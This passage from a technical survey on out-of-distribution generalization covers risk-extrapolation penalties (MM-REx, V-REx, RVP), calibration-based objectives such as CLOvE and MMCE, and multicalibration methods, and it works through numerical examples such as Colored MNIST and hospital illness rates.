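The shape rule has the lower worst-case extrapolated risk once $\lambda_{\min}$ drops below −0.5, and at −7 the extrapolation reaches the test environment. On Colored MNIST, where the best possible accuracy without color is 75%, Krueger and colleagues measured test accuracies of 22.3% for group DRO and 66.1% for MM-REx. They warn that some of the figures in this comparison depend on tuning against the test set.

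Extrapolation can also produce environments that cannot exist. When $\lambda_{\min}$ is below $-8$, the color in the table would have to agree with the label less than 0% of the time. Krueger and colleagues accept such negative probabilities as a side effect and point out that they can make a convex problem non-convex. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the objective grows without bound for any predictor whose training risks differ.

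### Penalizing the variance

The version that Krueger and colleagues recommend in practice, *Variance REx* (V-REx), replaces the maximum with a penalty:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(f), \ldots, R_m(f)\big).$$

With two environments, each risk lies half the gap away from their mean, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1, R_2) = \left(\frac{R_1 - R_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}(R_1 - R_2)^2.$$

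The color rule has a gap of 0.10 and a variance of 0.0025. Its risks add up to 0.30, against 0.50 for the shape rule, whose variance is zero. The shape rule therefore has a lower V-REx objective than the color rule only when $\lambda$ exceeds 80. Weights this large are normal for V-REx because squaring a small gap makes it much smaller.

The gradient shows how the penalty acts during training. Write $\bar R$ for the mean risk. The variance is the mean of the squared risks minus $\bar R^2$, and differentiating it gives

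$$\nabla \operatorname{Var} = \frac{2}{m}\sum_e R_e \nabla R_e - 2\bar R \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \nabla R_e = \frac{2}{m} \sum_e (R_e - \bar R)\, \nabla R_e.$$

Adding the gradient of the ordinary loss gives the full training signal:

$$\sum_e \left[1 + \frac{2\lambda}{m}(R_e - \bar R)\right] \nabla R_e.$$

V-REx is thus ordinary training with a changing weight on each environment, above 1 where the risk is above average and below 1 where it is below average. With two environments, the weights are $1 \pm \frac{\lambda}{2}|R_1 - R_2|$, so the better environment's weight is negative whenever the gap is larger than $2/\lambda$. For example, if the risks are 0.4 and 0.5 and $\lambda = 100$, the worse environment has a weight of 6 and the better one a weight of −4, so training pushes the loss in the better environment up. That loss need not rise, because the two environments share one model and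 a step that helps the worse one may help both. But if the model can close the gap only by doing worse in the better environment, a large enough $\lambda$ will make it do so.

Krueger and colleagues call this counterintuitive but regard it as sometimes necessary. In the two-bit problem, switching from color to shape raises the error from 10% to 25% in one environment and from 20% to 25% in the other. No method that refuses to give up accuracy in the first environment can find the shape rule. In their Colored MNIST experiment, $\lambda = 100$ gave the lowest worst-case training risk, which is where group DRO would stop. Stronger penalties raised the training risks further and made performance more even as the meaning of the color changed. (The same pressure is a hazard where the better context must not deteriorate, as in language-model safety training.)

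As the gap closes, the weights return to 1. In the example, a gap of 0.01 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5. MM-REx keeps its weights at, say, 2 and −1 until the two risks are equal, and swaps them as soon as the other environment has the higher risk. Krueger and colleagues think V-REx's smoother gradient explains why it trained more stably than MM-REx in their experiments.

### When equal risks reveal the causes of the label

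Krueger and colleagues prove that equality of risks across environments can be enough to recover the causal relationship. In their theorems, a predictor "satisfies REx" if it has exactly the same risk in every environment of a given set and no other predictor with this property has a lower risk.

The first theorem in "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" concerns linear models with squared error. Suppose that for each input there are three environments, each of which forces that input to a different fixed value. Then a predictor that satisfies REx has the true causal coefficients, which are zero for inputs that do not cause $Y$.

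The linear chain shows why. Hold the noise level $s$ fixed, predict $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$, and force $X_2$ to the value $x$. The risk becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - v_1X_1)^2\right] + v_2^2 x^2.$$

The values $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ give the same risk for any $v_2$, so two interventions may fail to expose a reliance on $X_2$. A third value, such as $x = 0$, gives a different risk unless $v_2 = 0$. If $X_1$ is forced to the value $x$ instead, and $v_2 = 0$, the risk is $(1 - v_1)^2x^2 + s$, which is constant only if $v_1 = 1$. The general proof applies this argument to the most downstream input with a wrong coefficient. The risk is a quadratic function of the forced value, and a quadratic takes any value at most twice, so three interventions cannot all yield the same risk. With ten inputs, the theorem requires thirty such environments.

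The second theorem does not assume linearity but requires far more environments. It covers any loss, such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities. If the risks are equal across all possible interventions on the inputs, a predictor that satisfies REx must output the causal distribution of $Y$ at every input. Any predictor that deviates at some input $x$ does worse than the causal one in the environment where every example has that input. Krueger and colleagues present this theorem only for insight, since the set of environments is uncountably infinite.

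Both theorems rest on three assumptions:

1. All the causes of $Y$ are among the inputs.
2. The environments differ through interventions on the inputs, never on $Y$ itself.
3. $Y$ is equally predictable at every input, so that even a perfect model has the same expected loss on every example.

The third assumption, which Krueger and colleagues call homoskedasticity, is the most demanding. Without it, the causal predictor can have unequal risks across environments. Suppose a correct model of handwritten digits errs on 5% of the neat ones and 30% of the messy ones. In an environment where 80% of the digits are neat, its risk is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.10$. In one where 40% are neat, its risk is 0.20. The color rule has the same two risks, so V-REx penalizes the correct model as much as the spurious one. For a yes/no label, the assumption means that every case is equally clear,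 which rules out most real classification problems.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from inherent noise and may force a model to perform equally badly in every environment. V-REx therefore fails when label noise differs between environments, as it does in the linear chain. However, its sensitivity to hard examples can help when only the distribution of inputs changes.

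### One number per environment

V-REx reduces each environment to a single number, its average loss. The definition of an invariant predictor instead concerns how often the label is positive among the cases that receive a given prediction. That frequency can differ substantially between two environments with the same average loss.

Suppose that a model assigns a probability of 70% to half the patients in each of two hospitals and 30% to the other half:

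| Prediction | Actually positive, hospital A | Squared error in A | Actually positive, hospital B | Squared error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0.13 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.29 | 10% | 0.13 |
| Average | 70% | 0.21 | 30% | 0.21 |

The V-REx penalty is zero, yet when the model predicts 70%, the outcome is nearly certain in hospital A and has a 50% chance in hospital B. The model's predictions are too low in A and too high in B, but both kinds of error result in the same loss.

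In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) show that equalizing risks across environments achieves little without also lowering the loss. They trained a network on Colored MNIST with an objective that held both training risks close to a preset level. Its best accuracy was almost the same whether the digit's shape was informative or pure noise, so the network had ignored the shape. It followed the color at one point in training and the opposite of the color at a later point. V-REx therefore relies on the ordinary loss to make the network use the shape.

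### Standard deviation instead of variance

Xie and colleagues propose a small change to V-REx, which they call Risk Variance Penalization (RVP). It penalizes the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance:

$$\min_f\ \bar R(f) + \lambda \operatorname{SD}\big(R_1(f), \ldots, R_m(f)\big).$$

The standard deviation arises from a worst-case problem, as do the objectives of group DRO and MM-REx. An adversary starts with equal weights of $1/m$ and changes them by amounts $v_e$ that sum to zero, where the vector $v$ has length at most $r$. The weighted risk is then $\bar R + \sum_e v_e(R_e - \bar R)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its maximum is $\bar R + r\sqrt{m}\,\operatorname{SD}$ if the weights may be negative. With two environments, RVP is identical to MM-REx at $\lambda = 1 - 2\lambda_{\min}$. With more than two, the value of $\lambda$ that matches a given $\lambda_{\min}$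 depends on the predictor.

Doubling the loss doubles both terms of RVP, so a given $\lambda$ sets the same trade-off at any loss scale, whereas in V-REx the variance term quadruples. The gradient of the RVP penalty also does not vanish as the risks converge, so a finite $\lambda$ can make them exactly equal. In the one-parameter example from the first section, replacing $\lambda x^2$ with $\lambda|x|$ makes the spurious weight exactly zero, not just small, for any $\lambda$ of 2 or more. The drawback of RVP is that its gradient jumps where the risks are equal, as in MM-REx.

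Because $\lambda$ no longer depends on the units of the loss, Xie and colleagues can offer a rule for choosing it: $\lambda = z/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training environments and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. They treat the training environments as a random sample from a larger population. For a fixed predictor, the mean risk plus $\lambda$ standard deviations is then an approximate upper confidence limit for the average risk in that population. For three environments and $z = 1.96$, $\lambda = 1.96/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.13$.

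This rule is hard to rely on. The normal approximation requires many more than three environments, and the limit applies to the average environment, not an extreme one. For two environments the rule gives $\lambda = 1.39$, but in the two-bit problem RVP prefers shape to color only above $\lambda = 2$, so at 1.39 it would still rely on color. Xie and colleagues tested the rule on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. RVP improved on ERM by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, but the standard deviations across ten repetitions ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points. On a second image collection, RVP did not consistently improve on ERM.

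Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, also treat environments as random draws, but aim for a bound on the risk that holds in most of them. They minimize a quantile of the risk, such as the level that 90% of environments stay below. To estimate this quantile from a few environments, they fit a smooth distribution to the training risks, with a tail that extends beyond the largest one. As the quantile approaches 100%, the method forces the risks to be equal, as V-REx does with a large $\lambda$. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this recovers the causal predictor, but again only under further conditions.

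### Comparing errors at every level of the prediction

A more recent penalty compares errors within each environment. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, assume that a numerical label equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise independent of that function's value. The causal predictor then has the same expected squared error among cases with low predictions as among cases with high ones, while the error of a predictor that uses a spurious feature often differs between the two groups.

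Their penalty, named after the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures departures from this flat pattern. With $S = (Y - f(X))^2$ for the squared error of one example, it is

$$T(f) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[S \cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(X) \le t\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[S]\; P\big(f(X) \le t\big)\Big)^2\right],$$

where the threshold $t$ follows the distribution of the model's own predictions. For each threshold, the formula compares the error that has accumulated among predictions up to $t$ with the amount one would expect if the error were spread evenly.

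For example, four cases ordered by their predictions might have squared errors of 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2. After the first case, the accumulated error is $1/4$ against an expected $2/4$, a difference of −0.25. The later differences are −0.5, −0.25 and 0, and the penalty is the mean of the four squared differences, 0.094. Four errors of 2 would give a penalty of zero. The average loss that V-REx uses is 2 for both sets of errors.

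The penalty is still related to REx. Yang and colleagues show that it is zero exactly when the risk is the same under every reweighting of the data by the model's prediction. Each reweighting acts as a synthetic environment, so the method can work with data from a single source. They also prove that adding $\lambda T(f)$ to the ordinary loss is equivalent to minimizing the worst risk over these reweightings, minus a cost for extreme ones. As in MM-REx, the weights may be negative.

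When several real environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty in each and average the results. The error must be flat within each environment but may differ in level between environments, so a noisier environment does not raise the causal predictor's penalty as it does in V-REx.

A predictor can have a flat error without being causal. If the inputs and label are jointly Gaussian, the errors of the ordinary least-squares fit are independent of the inputs, so its penalty is zero even when it relies on spurious features. This happens in the linear chain if only one environment is available. For centered Gaussian data, the squared error is flat exactly when the IRMv1 penalty under squared error is zero. In the chain with two environments, this is true only of the causal solution and the constant predictor, which Yang and colleagues exclude.

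Yang and colleagues ran a non-Gaussian simulation with one training environment, using a cause and an effect of the label as inputs. When they changed the effect's relationship with the label, the mean squared error of ERM rose from 2.86 to between 8.93 and 13.86. With a very strong penalty, the error was about 4.0 in every setting, close to that of the causal predictor.

They also predicted the activity of one gene in human cells from nine others and tested the models on 50 experiments that suppressed genes other than these ten. With only untreated cells for training, the penalty cut the largest error from 1.113 to 0.741. However, they chose $\lambda$ with knowledge of the test results and have no rule for choosing it from training data. Adding data from ten more experiments reduced the per-environment penalty's largest error only slightly, to 0.729. A method that penalizes the amount by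 which each environment's loss exceeds that of a reference environment reached 0.688, and combining the two reached 0.677. Differences in average loss between environments, the only information V-REx uses, therefore provided information that the error pattern within each environment did not.

The penalty does not suit yes/no labels. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, its expected squared error at a prediction $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. Requiring equal error across environments would penalize such a model for being more certain in some environments than in others.

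## Penalties on calibration error in each environment

Wald and colleagues begin with a model that gives certain patients a 90% probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. Because the same prediction corresponds to different illness rates, the features behind it may well be spurious. If 90% of the patients were ill in both hospitals, this would suggest that the model is robust. The difference between the hospitals is not visible in the pooled data if both contribute equal numbers of these patients, because 90% are then ill overall and the prediction looks exactly right.

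A predictor $f$ is *calibrated* in environment $e$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X) = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that } f \text{ outputs in } e,$$

where $Y$ is 0 or 1. *Multi-domain calibration* requires this in every training environment separately. An invariant predictor only needs the frequency of positive labels at $p$ to be the same everywhere. A calibrated one needs that frequency to be $p$ itself.

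A predictor calibrated in every training environment is also calibrated in any environment whose distribution is a linear combination of the training distributions. This follows because calibration amounts to $\mathbb{E}_e[(Y - p)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) = p\}] = 0$, and a weighted sum of zeros is zero. The weights can be negative, as in MM-REx. In the Colored MNIST version of the two-bit problem, the test distribution is eight times one training distribution minus seven times the other, so a predictor calibrated in both training environments is also calibrated at test time. Equal risks and zero IRMv1 derivatives extend to such combinations too, but they guarantee less about individual predictions.

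For environments outside this family, Wald and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables and that the environment never affects the label directly. With linear models and Gaussian data, they prove that calibration in enough different environments removes the spurious features. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that the second assumption fails if hospitals use different criteria to diagnose the same disease. When it fails, there is generally no invariant representation of the input. They instead model each environment's effect as a random shift and average over it.

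### Calibration and invariance

Lemma 1 in Wald and colleagues connects the two properties for yes/no labels. It has two parts:

1. A predictor that is calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them.
2. For any invariant predictor $f$, there is a single function $g$ such that $g(f(X))$ is calibrated in every training environment and has no higher squared error than $f$ in any of them.

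The first part follows from the definitions. If, in each environment, the label is positive with frequency $p$ among the examples where the model outputs $p$, then that frequency is the same in every environment where $p$ occurs.

For the second part, let $q$ be the frequency of positive labels among cases with the prediction $p$. Invariance means that $q$ is the same in every environment, so one function $g$ can replace $p$ with $q$ in all of them. The new predictions are calibrated. If $g$ maps several old predictions to the same $q$, each of those groups has the frequency $q$, and so does their union. To see what happens to the squared error, suppose that we replace $p$ with an arbitrary value $v$. The expected squared error in this group becomes

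$$(v - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

which is lowest at $v = q$. The replacement therefore cannot raise the error in any environment.

For example, if 80% of the patients with a 90% predicted chance of illness are ill in each hospital, the model is invariant but not calibrated. Changing the prediction to 80% lowers the squared error for these patients from 0.17 to 0.16 in each hospital. If 85% were ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, no single replacement would be calibrated in both.

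Calibration in every environment is sufficient for invariance but not necessary. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a model whose probabilities are off by 0.1 in the same direction in every environment. This model is invariant, but a calibration penalty still penalizes it. That does little harm if the model is flexible enough to represent the corrected version, which is at least as accurate.

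### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It uses the model's *confidence*, which is the probability it gives to its own predicted label, so a 10% probability of illness is a 90% confidence in "healthy". One sorts the $N$ cases into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|,$$

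where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that the result depends on the bins. Suppose that half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 72% and are right 82% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 78% and are right 68% of the time. With the ten bins that Wald and colleagues use, both halves fall into the bin from 70% to 80%. The average confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two halves fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

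ECE also ignores the direction of an error, which matters when comparing environments. Yoshida and Naganuma judge variants of IRM by how similar their ECE is across environments, and treat equal values as approximate invariance. But in the hospital example that opened this section, the ECE for the 90% predictions is 0.05 in both hospitals, yet the model is not invariant. Their approximation rules this case out by assuming that models are overconfident in every environment. They also report that models with similar ECE across environments were usually well calibrated in their experiments.

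A training penalty cannot use ECE directly because it changes in jumps. When a confidence rises from 0.749 to 0.751, the case can move to another bin and abruptly alter both bins' averages. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replace the bins with a smooth comparison of pairs of examples, the *maximum mean calibration error* (MMCE). Its square, for a batch of $m$ examples, is

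$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\, k(r_i, r_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's confidence on example $i$, and the correctness $c_i$ is 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gives $c_i - r_i = 0.1$ and a wrong one gives $-0.9$. If the model is right nine times out of ten at that confidence, these differences average to zero.

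The *kernel* $k$ weights each pair. It equals 1 when the two confidences are the same and decreases as they move apart. If the model is overconfident in some range, the average difference there is negative, and the products of pairs from that range have a positive sum.

### MMCE on a batch of four

Take four patients, with 1 as the label for illness:

| Predicted probability of illness | Label | Confidence $r$ | Correctness $c$ | $c - r$ |
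|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

Wald and colleagues use the kernel $k(r, r') = \exp(-2.5\,(r - r')^2)$, which is 1 for equal confidences and 0.80 between 0.6 and 0.9. The sum has sixteen terms:

- The four terms within the 0.9 group add up to $(0.1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.64$.
- The four terms within the 0.6 group add up to $(0.4 + 0.4)^2 = 0.64$.
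- The eight terms between the groups add up to $2 \times (-0.8) \times 0.8 \times 0.80 = -1.02$.

The total is 0.26. Dividing by 16 gives a squared MMCE of 0.016, so the MMCE is 0.13. The ECE of the same batch is 0.4, since each group's accuracy differs from its confidence by 0.4. Kumar and colleagues prove that MMCE never exceeds ECE for kernels whose largest value is 1.

The negative terms appear because the model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and the kernel lets these errors partly offset each other. Kumar and colleagues use a kernel that decreases faster, $\exp(-|r - r'|/0.4)$. Its value between the two groups is only 0.47, and the squared MMCE is 0.042. The confidence in a yes/no prediction lies between 0.5 and 1, so the kernel of Wald and colleagues never drops below 0.54. Their penalty can therefore be small even when the model is considerably overconfident at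 some confidences and underconfident at others.

On the full data distribution, MMCE is zero exactly when the confidences are calibrated. Kumar and colleagues show that MMCE is the largest value that $\mathbb{E}[(c - r)\,u(r)]$ can take when $u$ ranges over a family of smooth weighting functions defined by the kernel. If the confidences are calibrated, $c - r$ averages to zero at every confidence, so the expectation is zero for every $u$. If they are not, a function that peaks where the error lies gives a nonzero result. Both kernels are *universal*, meaning that their families contain functions close to any such peak. An MMCE of zero does not always mean that the probabilities are calibrated, since a 70% and a 30% prediction have the same confidence.

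During training, the correctness $c_i$ changes only when the predicted label flips, so Kumar and colleagues compute gradients through the confidences alone. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) repeated its weighted MMCE experiments with a fully differentiable substitute and reached the same qualitative conclusions.

The penalty works only if the network misclassifies some training examples. It pairs confident mistakes with correct answers of similar confidence and pushes down the confidence of those correct answers, while the ordinary loss keeps pushing it up. If the network classifies every training example correctly, the penalty is lowest at 100% confidence, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can no longer prevent overfitting. The same problem arises with several environments, because a network that has memorized all its training data can be perfectly calibrated in every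 training environment whatever features it uses.

### CLOvE and the need for accuracy

Wald and colleagues compute the squared MMCE in each training environment and add up the results. They call the sum *Calibration Loss Over Environments* (CLOvE) and train with

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda \sum_e \text{MMCE}_e^2(f).$$

In the hospital example, every confidence is 0.9, so all kernel values are 1 and each environment's penalty is the square of its average error. The average errors are −0.05 and 0.05, so CLOvE is $0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005$. On the pooled data, the errors cancel and MMCE is zero. Ordinary training already encourages calibration on the pooled data, because cross-entropy and squared error are lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. CLOvE also penalizes miscalibration within each environment.

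A model can be calibrated or invariant without being informative, so the ordinary loss has to remain in the objective. In the Colored MNIST version of the two-bit problem, CLOvE is zero both for a model that always outputs 50% and for one that outputs 75% or 25% depending on the shape. The ordinary loss selects the shape model because its squared error is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the constant model. Forecasters call this informativeness *sharpness*, meaning that predictions should be as far from the overall average as the evidence allows.

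The ordinary loss is also lower for a model that uses color. A model that outputs 85% or 15% depending on the color has a squared error of 0.0925 in one training environment and 0.1625 in the other. The total is 0.255, compared with 0.375 for the shape model. The color model's CLOvE penalty is 0.005, so the shape model has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds 24.

### Correcting a finished model

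Wald and colleagues also propose a lighter method that leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its outputs. Ordinary *isotonic regression* takes a model's predictions on validation data and fits a function $z$ that minimizes the squared error of the corrected predictions. The function must be nondecreasing, so a higher original prediction never receives a lower corrected one. *Robust isotonic regression* fits the correction to the environment with the largest error:

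$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \text{ nondecreasing}}\ \max_e\ \frac{1}{N_e} \sum_{i=1}^{N_e} \big(z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\big)^2,$$

where $f_{e,i}$ and $y_{e,i}$ are the prediction and label for example $i$ of environment $e$, and $N_e$ is the number of examples. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The correction can change yes/no decisions by moving the point at which a prediction crosses 50%, and it improved accuracy in most of their benchmark tests.

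The purpose of the maximum is to limit the worst miscalibration in any environment, but squared error also includes the randomness of the labels. Suppose that the patients with a 90% prediction are the only ones, and that the correction changes 90% to $v$. The squared errors are

$$(v - 0.85)^2 + 0.1275 \quad \text{and} \quad (v - 0.95)^2 + 0.0475.$$

The first hospital has the larger error for every $v$ above 0.5 because its outcomes are less certain. The robust correction therefore sets $v = 0.85$, which is correct for the first hospital but 0.10 too low for the second. The uncorrected prediction of 0.90 is off by only 0.05 in each.

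A nondecreasing function can merge predictions but cannot reverse their order. In the two-bit problem, a model whose predictions depend mainly on shape and slightly on color has two high outputs and two low ones. Merging each pair would remove the dependence on color and leave an invariant predictor. If the predictions depend more on color than on shape, as they do under ordinary training in the Colored MNIST version, no nondecreasing correction can recover a predictor that uses only shape.

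In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) let the correction vary with the input. They start from temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number before converting them into probabilities and so never changes the predicted label. They group calibration data from several environments into clusters of similar images, fit a separate number to each cluster, and correct a new image with the number from the nearest cluster. On the Office-Home image collection, the ECE was 8.86 percentage points lower than with methods that adapt to unlabeled test data. The method assumes covariate shift, so it addresses unfamiliar inputs but not spurious features.

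### Numerical labels

Wald and colleagues' calibration condition for regression covers both the mean and the variance of the label. The model has two outputs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In every environment, the cases that share a given pair of outputs must have an average label of $\alpha$ and an average squared label of $\beta$, so the variance of their labels must be $\beta - \alpha^2$. The earlier prediction of a five-day stay was right on average in two hospitals, but the spread of stays differed greatly between them. A model that gives the same two outputs in both hospitals therefore cannot be calibrated in both.

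*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows by example that calibrating the variance without the mean can be impossible. Suppose the outcome is always 0 in one group and always 1 in another. The variance within each group is zero, so a model that outputs only a variance must output zero for both. But if the groups are equally large, the variance across all cases with that output is 1/4. A model that also outputs each group's mean avoids this problem because its outputs for the two groups differ.

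CLOvE does not cover regression because it compares confidence with correctness, and a numerical prediction is not simply right or wrong. For their one regression task, predicting wealth from satellite images, Wald and colleagues used only corrections after training. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) has since introduced kernel measures of calibration that can be used in training for both classification and regression. A regression version of CLOvE could naturally build on these.

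### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* requires calibration within many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. It comes from research on fairness, where, as Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, recount, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\, h(X) \mid f(X)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every group function } h,$$

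where $h(X)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. More generally, $h$ can give each case any weight.

The standard algorithms repeatedly find the group with the largest remaining error and correct the predictions for that group. In simulations by Ye and Li, using more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall squared error, so they recommend stopping early. The data requirements can be prohibitive. According to *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025), existing efficient constructions need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, which is ten billion samples for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

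Multicalibration helps under covariate shift because reweighting the training data can reproduce a new mix of inputs. If the required weights are among the group functions, the predictor stays calibrated on the new mix. Ye and Li prove an upper limit on the average error on the new data for cases where the group functions only approximate the weights. This limit rises as the approximation gets worse.

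*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows exactly when a model stays calibrated under covariate shift. A model may predict 70% for some cases that are nearly certain and others whose true probability is close to 50%. That prediction stays as well calibrated as before if the average true probability of the cases that receive it stays the same, even when the inputs look very different. Dong, Jiang and Yang turn this condition into a training penalty, but it requires unlabeled data from the new environment and a second classifier to estimate the true probabilities.

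Multicalibration over groups that depend only on the inputs does not remove spurious features, because the true conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ on the pooled data is multicalibrated for any such groups. In the two-bit problem, that predictor uses the color.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, close this gap by letting the group functions depend on the label as well. Each environment gets the function

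$$h_e(x, y) = \frac{p_e(x, y)}{p_S(x, y)},$$

where $p_S$ is the distribution of the pooled data. Weighting the pool by $h_e$ reproduces environment $e$. In the two-bit problem, the color agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 85% of the time in the pool. Cases where they agree therefore get a weight of $0.90/0.85 = 1.06$, and the others get $0.10/0.15 = 0.67$. A model that predicts 85% from the color is calibrated on the unweighted pool, but with these weights its error is 0.05.

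With these functions, exact multicalibration is the same as invariance together with calibration on the pool. Wu and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the mean squared calibration error is at most $\alpha$ for every group function, then adjusting the predictions cannot lower the squared error in any environment by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. This guarantee can be very loose. For the color model, $\alpha = 0.0025$, so the bound is 0.10, but the largest possible gain is only 0.0025.

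Letting the group functions depend on the label also means that a multicalibrated predictor may not exist. For example, if $h(x, y) = y$, only a predictor that always equals the label is multicalibrated. A larger collection of group functions protects against more kinds of change but leaves fewer multicalibrated predictors.

Wu and colleagues use these group functions in an algorithm called MC-Pseudolabel, which needs no penalty weight $\lambda$:

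1. Train a model in the ordinary way and round its predictions to a fixed set of levels.
2. At each level, fit the labels with a linear combination of the group functions. The fitted values are "pseudolabels", which depend on both the inputs and the true label.
3. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the inputs alone.
4. Repeat until the second step stops improving the fit.

If the second step brings almost no improvement, the model is approximately multicalibrated. Wu and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best predictor on the stable features, but only for Gaussian data and a suitable choice of group functions.

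The MC-Pseudolabel paper tested its method on numerical labels and included CLOvE among the baselines. When predicting incomes in new groups of occupations, with settings chosen without test data, MC-Pseudolabel had an error of 0.428, against 0.455 for CLOvE and 0.487 for ERM. On the satellite images, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with actual wealth, against 0.46 for CLOvE and 0.48 for ERM, but the uncertainties of 0.06 to 0.09 are larger than these differences.

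## Does a zero penalty mean the predictor is invariant?

A predictor that is exactly calibrated in every training environment is also invariant across them. However, a zero penalty does not guarantee invariance for IRMv1, V-REx, or the form of CLOvE that Wald and colleagues trained with.

A penalty's *zero set* is the set of predictors to which it assigns the value zero in every training environment. When $\lambda$ is very large, training selects roughly the member of the zero set with the lowest ordinary loss. A non-invariant member is therefore harmful when its training loss is lower than that of every invariant member. This happens for IRMv1 in a problem with only two binary inputs.

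### Miscalibration plus noise

Squared error puts the three penalties on one scale. Let $q_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f]$ be the average label in environment $e$ among the cases that receive the prediction $f$. The risk then splits into two parts:

$$R_e(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f - q_e(f))^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_e\big[\operatorname{Var}_e(Y \mid f)\big]}_{\text{remaining noise}}.$$

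This follows from writing $f - Y$ as $(f - q_e) + (q_e - Y)$ and squaring it. Among cases that share a prediction, $f - q_e$ is a fixed number and $q_e - Y$ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. Wald and colleagues give the same split for yes/no labels, where forecasters call the second part *refinement*.

Calibration requires the miscalibration to be zero in each environment and places no condition on the noise. V-REx requires the sum of the two parts to be equal across environments, so higher miscalibration in one environment can hide behind lower noise there. IRMv1 depends only on the miscalibration, but it reduces the gap $f - q_e$ to a single weighted average. With half-squared loss, its derivative is

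$$\mathbb{E}_e[(f - Y)f] = \mathbb{E}_e[(f - q_e(f))\,f].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of this number by the miscalibration times $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero whenever the miscalibration is zero. The penalty can also be zero for a miscalibrated predictor, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average.

### Calibration as a family of tests

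A predictor's average label matches its prediction everywhere in environment $e$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_e[(f - Y)\,h(f)] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } h.$$

A calibrated predictor passes every such test for the same reason that its MMCE is zero. Conversely, if the condition holds for every $h$, it holds for $h(f) = f - q_e(f)$, where the left side is the miscalibration.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, derive the same family of tests from IRM. They nudge every output $f$ by a small amount $\varepsilon h(f)$ and check whether the risk changes. With half-squared loss, it changes by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_e[(f - Y)h(f)]$ to first order. In their formulation, a predictor satisfies IRM if no such nudge changes the risk to first order in any environment. Since the loss is convex, this also means that no function of the outputs has lower risk than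 the outputs themselves in any environment. Applied to finished predictions, the full IRM constraint is therefore the same as mean calibration in every environment. IRMv1 keeps only the test $h(f) = f$, where the nudge is proportional to the output.

Huh and Baidya point out that this form, like calibration, requires slightly more than invariance. The invariant model that predicted 90% where 80% of patients were ill therefore has a nonzero IRMv1 penalty.

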